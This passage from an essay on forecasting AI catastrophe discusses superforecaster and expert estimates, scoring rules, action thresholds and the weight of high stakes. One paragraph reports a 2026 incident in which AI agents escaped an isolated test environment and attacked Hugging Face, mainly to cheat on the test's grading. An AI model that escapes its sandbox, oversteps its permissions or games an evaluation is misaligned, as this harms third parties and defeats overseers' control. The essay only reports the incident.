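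We can apply the second figure to the superforecasters' 0.38%, although it comes from different people and concerns a less extreme event. A superforecaster who went from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would move from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the experts' 3%. If her credence in rapid progress instead rose from 10% to 60%, her forecast would rise to about 0.9%. So the surprise about AI progress could justify doubling or tripling her forecast, but it can't explain the whole disagreement. The rest is about what very capable AI systems would do and whether people could stop them, and a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence about either.

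The tournament's data support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. With 169 people, a correlation above about 0.15 would probably have shown up. But the accuracy scores were based on 38 questions, which measure skill only roughly and covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The result is evidence against the idea that better forecasters in general see more or less danger, but it is weaker evidence about people who are good at forecasting AI in particular.

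The superforecasters' general record is also less reason to trust their extinction forecasts than it might seem. A simple rule that predicted no change did better than the typical individual, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Expecting things to stay the same leads to good scores on such questions and low forecasts of extinction, but it failed on AI progress.

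Evidence about how AI systems behave should matter more than test scores. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's summary of the investigation, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was graded and cheat on it.

The LEAP panel had finished its forecasts a month earlier. Its closest question was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Cyberattacks were among the causes panelists mentioned most often. The Hugging Face attack was much too small to resolve the question, and even an event that met the threshold would be far from killing a tenth of humanity.

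A single incident in which AI agents attack a company to cheat on a test can change a forecaster's credence in an AI catastrophe. If a superforecaster at 2.13% thinks such an attack is twice as probable in a world heading for a catastrophe as in one that isn't, she should move to about 4.2%. To reach the experts' 12%, she would have to think it more than six times as probable. A factor of six seems hard to defend from one incident because, although such an attack is worrying, it might also prompt developers to fix the problem while the damage is small.

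Researchers can look for better questions in advance. In one project, they interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would affect their credence in AI extinction by 2100. By their estimates, the questions resolving in 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The comparison relies on eight people's judgement, but it suggests forecasters could learn more about catastrophe by 2030 than they have from the tests so far.

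## Whether the stakes should change the credence

The standard view in decision theory is that people should not raise their credence in an AI catastrophe just because it would kill a large share of humanity. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, uses one function for how good or bad each consequence is and another for how probable it is. The stakes affect the decision when a person multiplies the two to choose what to do.

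One reason to keep the stakes from changing the credence is that people need to use the same credence for many decisions. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a government $10 trillion and a small insurer $100 million. If the size of the loss determined the credence, somebody advising both would need two different credences in the same event. And if she raised her credence because the loss was large, then multiplied that credence by the loss to calculate the expected loss, she would count the size of the loss twice.

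### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a catastrophe were coming. A person whose credence in the catastrophe is p expects the precaution to save pL, so it is worth buying when p is greater than C/L, the action threshold c. A $1 billion precaution against a $10 trillion loss has a threshold of 0.01%. If the precaution would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 0.1%.

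The stakes can therefore change a decision without changing the credence. Ten trillion dollars is a low figure for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people, because it comes to about $12,000 a death. At $1 million a death, the loss is $820 trillion, and the threshold for the same precaution falls to one in 820,000. Somebody with a credence of one in a million would then pay up to $820 million for it instead of $10 million.

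### A score as an average over decisions

Thresholds also explain the log score's infinite penalty. Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that proper scores and simple choices between two actions are special cases of a single method for comparing forecasters. Levinstein (2017) explains the connection step by step in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*.

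Suppose a decision has threshold c, meaning that the precaution costs a fraction c of the loss L. A person who relies on a report of q buys the precaution if q is greater than c. If she doesn't buy it and the event happens, she is worse off by 1 − c, as a fraction of L, than if she had bought it, because she suffers the whole loss but saved the cost of the precaution. If she buys it and the event doesn't happen, she has wasted c.

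She doesn't yet know which decisions she will face, so she gives each threshold a weight w(c) and adds up the losses. If the event happens, her report led to the wrong choice at every threshold above q, and her penalty is

∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from q to 1.

If it doesn't happen, the wrong choices were at the thresholds below q, and her penalty is

∫ c w(c) dc, from 0 to q.

Any score built this way is proper. A person with credence p does best to act when p is greater than the threshold c, so reporting p gives her the best choice at every threshold. Reporting a different number q gives her the wrong choice at the thresholds between p and q, and each of these mistakes has an expected loss equal to the distance between p and c. If every threshold has some weight, only the honest report avoids all of these losses.

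The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) produces the log score. The factor 1 − c cancels in the first integral, leaving the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q. The second integral becomes −ln(1 − q) in the same way. A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score. (*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the Brier case and leaves the logarithmic one as an exercise for the reader.)

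A report of zero receives an infinite log penalty because a person who relies on it refuses every precaution, including those worth taking even at tiny probabilities, and the log score gives these enormous weight. Each tenfold range of thresholds adds 2.30 nats to the penalty, so the range from one in ten million to one in a million adds as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

| Score | Weight on threshold c | Largest penalty if the event happens | Part of it from thresholds below 1% |
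|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1/(c(1 − c)) | unlimited | all but 4.61 nats |
| α = ½, β = 1 | 1/√c | 1.33 | 15% |
| Brier score | 2 | 1 | 2% |

The score in the middle row is from the family that Raghu and colleagues use. Its weight also grows without limit near zero, but slowly enough that the total penalty stays finite. The penalty becomes infinite only if the weight grows about as fast as 1/c.

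### Do decisions with tiny thresholds matter?

In Levinstein's account, the weight on a threshold is the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes of that decision. The stakes are therefore a legitimate reason to choose one score over another, because they help determine how much each mistake counts.

In Levinstein's example, a homeowner with a 1% credence that her house will burn down next year would pay much more for insurance than one with a credence of 0.01%. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million would have almost no practical effect on her, so the log score doesn't perfectly match what matters in practice. An AI catastrophe would cost far more than a house, so smaller probabilities become relevant. With $10 trillion at stake, a $5 million precaution is worth buying if the probability is one in a million, but not if it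 is one in ten million.

Even so, the relevant thresholds don't extend to zero. If $10 trillion is at stake and nobody would assess a precaution costing less than $1 million, thresholds below one in ten million are irrelevant. The largest possible log penalty is then 16.1 nats.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, derive versions of the log and Brier scores that count only a chosen range of thresholds. They were responding to medical researchers who had complained that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would use. Apart from constants that no forecaster can affect, a log score restricted to thresholds from 0.1% to 99.9% is the same as the ordinary log score with reports limited to that range, as on Metaculus. So an organiser who sets that limit in effect ignores decisions with thresholds below 0.1%, including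 the one about the $1 billion precaution.

Many researchers use measures that ignore most differences between probabilities. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of them, the most common measure for yes-or-no predictions was accuracy, the share of correct answers, which counts only whether each forecast falls on the right side of 50%. Forecasts of 1% and one in a million therefore both count as "no". Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, point out the same weakness in comparisons of methods for combining forecasts. Several methods combine forecasts of 30% and 80% into noticeably different probabilities, but all lead to the same decision at a 50% threshold.

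### Which decisions a floor gets wrong

A credence floor is inconsistent and can also lead to bad decisions, but only when the threshold for acting lies between the credence the evidence supports and the floor. Suppose the evidence supports one in a million, the floor is 1%, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A precaution that removes the whole risk is worth $10 million, but someone using the floor would pay up to $100 billion for it.

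| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | Credence of one in a million | Floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | one in 2 million | buy | buy |
| $1 billion | 0.01% | don't buy | buy |
| $50 billion | 0.5% | don't buy | buy |
| $1 trillion | 10% | don't buy | don't buy |

The floor doesn't change her decisions about the cheapest and most expensive precautions, but it leads her to pay $990 million more for the $1 billion one than it is worth.

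The opposite mistake is to believe one in a million when the right probability is 1%. She then refuses every precaution that costs between $10 million and $100 billion, the same range as before. Which mistake is worse depends on the price. For a $1 billion precaution, overestimating the risk wastes $0.99 billion, while underestimating it gives up an expected net benefit of $99 billion. For a $90 billion precaution, overestimating wastes almost $90 billion, while underestimating gives up only $10 billion. The two mistakes are about equally bad at $50 billion.

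The log score treats the underestimate as about eight times worse because it gives so much weight to cheap precautions. That weighting is reasonable for a government deciding whether to fund safety tests, but an overestimate may be the worse error for someone deciding on very expensive measures, such as stopping AI development. Someone worried about missing cheap precautions can simply take them, because they are worth taking even at a low credence. If she raises her credence instead, she will also spend too much on expensive ones.

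High stakes give a forecaster a good reason to check her credence. If she believes the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, the log penalty she expects is too small to justify an afternoon of checking, but the money at stake can justify much more. Suppose she thinks a $1 million study has a one in 20,000 chance of raising her credence to 1%, and would otherwise lower it to about one in two million. At 1%, she would buy a $1 billion precaution that reduces the expected loss by $100 billion, for a net gain of $99 billion. The study is therefore worth about $5 million to her, even though the precaution isn't worth buying at her current credence.

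### Losses without limit

As the loss grows, every threshold falls towards zero. Some people count extinction as an almost unimaginably large loss because it would prevent the existence of everyone who might ever be born. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that, on this view, reducing the risk would always be everybody's top priority. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God however unlikely he is to exist, because the loss from not believing is infinite.

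If the loss were infinite, any credence above zero would justify every precaution that reduced the risk, so a credence of one in a million would justify the same spending as a credence of 10%. The log score's infinite penalty is a different problem, because it affects only people who report zero.

Assuming infinite losses also gives no guidance when a precaution carries its own risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. If there is any chance they are right, someone who assumes infinite losses has an infinite expected loss whether she supports restrictions or opposes them, so she can't use expected values to decide which is worse. If she assumes finite losses, she can use her credences to compare the two risks.

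The worry remains even if infinite losses are ruled out. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk would justify far more spending and perhaps stopping AI development. They conclude that governments shouldn't base such decisions on probabilities that don't come from a reliable method.

### Using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on grounds of political legitimacy, arguing that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops a company from releasing a model openly owes the company an explanation, and a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. They also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI disaster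 at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful even if the risk is negligible. This is a sensible place to start, but a government that adopted only policies worth having at zero risk would make the same choices as one that was certain no catastrophe would happen. A reader of their essay asks whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high, and how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

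A Metaculus employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that "negligible" is also an estimate, and a vaguer one than a number. The employee recommends that policymakers ask how high a risk they would find unacceptable, which is in effect a threshold. As an example of a useful forecast of an unusual event, the employee cites the Metaculus community's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. It rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by February 11, 2022, when some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded thirteen days later. This shows that probabilities can help with events that have no close precedent, but those forecasters had new evidence every week and learned the answer within months.

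Thresholds can also make the disagreement between forecasters less important. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of an AI catastrophe was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. If the loss is $10 trillion and a precaution would remove the whole risk, these estimates lead to different decisions only when the precaution costs between $213 billion and $1.2 trillion. At $1 billion, the precaution is worth buying on either estimate, so a government doesn't need to know which group is right. It would still need a reason to reject a probability of one in a million, because the precaution would then be worth only $10 million.

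Real precautions rarely remove the whole risk, though. Another reader of the essay points out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which forecasts of catastrophe don't show. For example, a $1 billion programme would only just pay for itself if it lowered the risk from 2.13% to 2.12%, and a forecast of the overall risk can't show whether it would.

Scores are harder to connect to decisions when the decision can affect the event being forecast. Levinstein assumes that it doesn't, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. But a policy meant to prevent an AI catastrophe can affect whether one happens. The relevant credence is the probability of a catastrophe without the policy, and once a government has adopted the policy, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 10% may have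 been wrong, or the policy may have worked.

I think this is a better reason for caution about using the numbers in policy than the comparison with Pascal's wager.

### Probabilities that leave out the size of the loss

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb has a different complaint about forecasting scores. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), he and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, distinguish yes-or-no predictions from real exposures, where the gain or loss depends on the size of the event. Taleb's *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) adds that under some conditions a good record on yes-or-no questions may even indicate poor results in practice. For example, a trader who bets every month that there will be no crash is nearly always right and can still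 go bankrupt.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance to an AI accident that kills more than 1,000 people next year. One thinks such an accident would kill about 2,000. The other agrees, except that she thinks one in a thousand of these accidents would kill a billion. The expected death toll is about 20 for the first forecaster and about 10,000 for the second, so the second should be willing to spend about 500 times as much on prevention. Yet both would receive the same score on the yes-or-no question under any scoring rule.

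Taleb is right that a probability alone isn't enough to make a decision. Setting the action threshold also requires an estimate of the loss, and a good log score doesn't show that a forecaster can provide one. But this matters less for the catastrophe question than for the question about 1,000 deaths. If AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the number of deaths can vary only by a factor of ten, while people's credences range from above 10% to below one in a million. For those who also care about future generations, the difference between killing nearly everyone and everyone may be enormous, so they need a separate forecast of extinction.

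Taleb and several colleagues later called research on superforecasting a "masquerade" that claims to measure extreme risks with sports-like tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the research aimed to help intelligence analysts answer short-term questions, not to measure extreme risks. The researchers chose events that experts thought had a 10–90% chance of happening. Tetlock and his coauthors propose that forecasters supply accurate probabilities and policymakers decide when a risk is high enough to sound the alarm. As in the standard view, the stakes affect that threshold rather than the credence.

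They illustrate this with hypothetical curves based on earlier tournaments. Superforecasters who raised the alarm before 84% of the events that happen would also raise it for 50% of those that don't, and ordinary forecasters would raise it for 67%. If superforecasters could do as well on an event with a probability of 1%, their alarm would raise the probability to about 1.7%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to about 0.3%. A precaution worth taking at any probability above 0.01% would be worth taking either way. Better forecasting would help only with precautions that have higher thresholds, which gives some support to Taleb's view that people should prepare for ruinous risks without waiting for good forecasts.

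But somebody still has to decide which risks deserve preparation. Taleb and his colleagues accept that some claims of danger are frivolous, and Tetlock and colleagues argue that we can't reject those without at least a rough judgement of probability. Otherwise, any vocal group with a worst-case story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants precautions without probabilities, but it gives less support to the claim that superforecasters' probabilities of extinction are accurate. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods may help less as events become rarer, and they suggest other scores for such events, including the log score.

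### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers respond to Pascal's wager with the opposite of a credence floor. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, however much is at stake. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Monton calls this "Nicolausian discounting" after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox.

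In the St. Petersburg paradox, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected prize, because the prize doubles whenever the probability halves. The expected prize is therefore infinite, but few people would pay even $100 to play. If we ignore results with a probability below one in a million, only the first 19 count, and the expected prize is $19.

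Suppose someone with a credence of one in a million in an AI catastrophe makes decisions by ignoring any possibility with a credence below one in 100,000. The precaution that was worth $10 million to her, and would be worth $100 billion under a 1% floor, is now worth nothing. Unlike a floor, this rule needn't change her credence, so she can still report one in a million and avoid the infinite penalty for reporting zero.

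The main objection is that she would then refuse even excellent bets. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that people who exclude a possibility in this way won't take any bet on it. She would turn down a one-cent ticket that paid $1 million in the event of a catastrophe, even though it is worth $1 by her own credence. She would also refuse to spend one cent on preventing the catastrophe.

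Like a floor, the rule gives different answers depending on how people divide up a risk. A 1% chance of catastrophe between 2027 and 2100, spread evenly over the days, is about one in 2.7 million a day. Someone who ignored every risk below one in a million would never pay for a precaution that worked for one day at a time, even if it cost almost nothing. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seatbelt as a way to reduce a larger overall risk. That is sensible for seatbelts, but someone must then decide which risks to add together before applying the cut-off.

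Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that we sometimes have good reasons to round very low probabilities down to zero. One possible reason is that we can't estimate them reliably. This works well when a stranger promises you a fortune in return for your wallet, because the promise is your only reason to expect the money. It works less well for AI catastrophe, because if you doubt an argument that the probability is one in a million, you should usually raise your credence.

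Discounting small probabilities can't settle the main disagreement about AI. A cut-off high enough to dismiss the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction would also dismiss a homeowner's 0.1% chance of a fire, so she would have to cancel her insurance.
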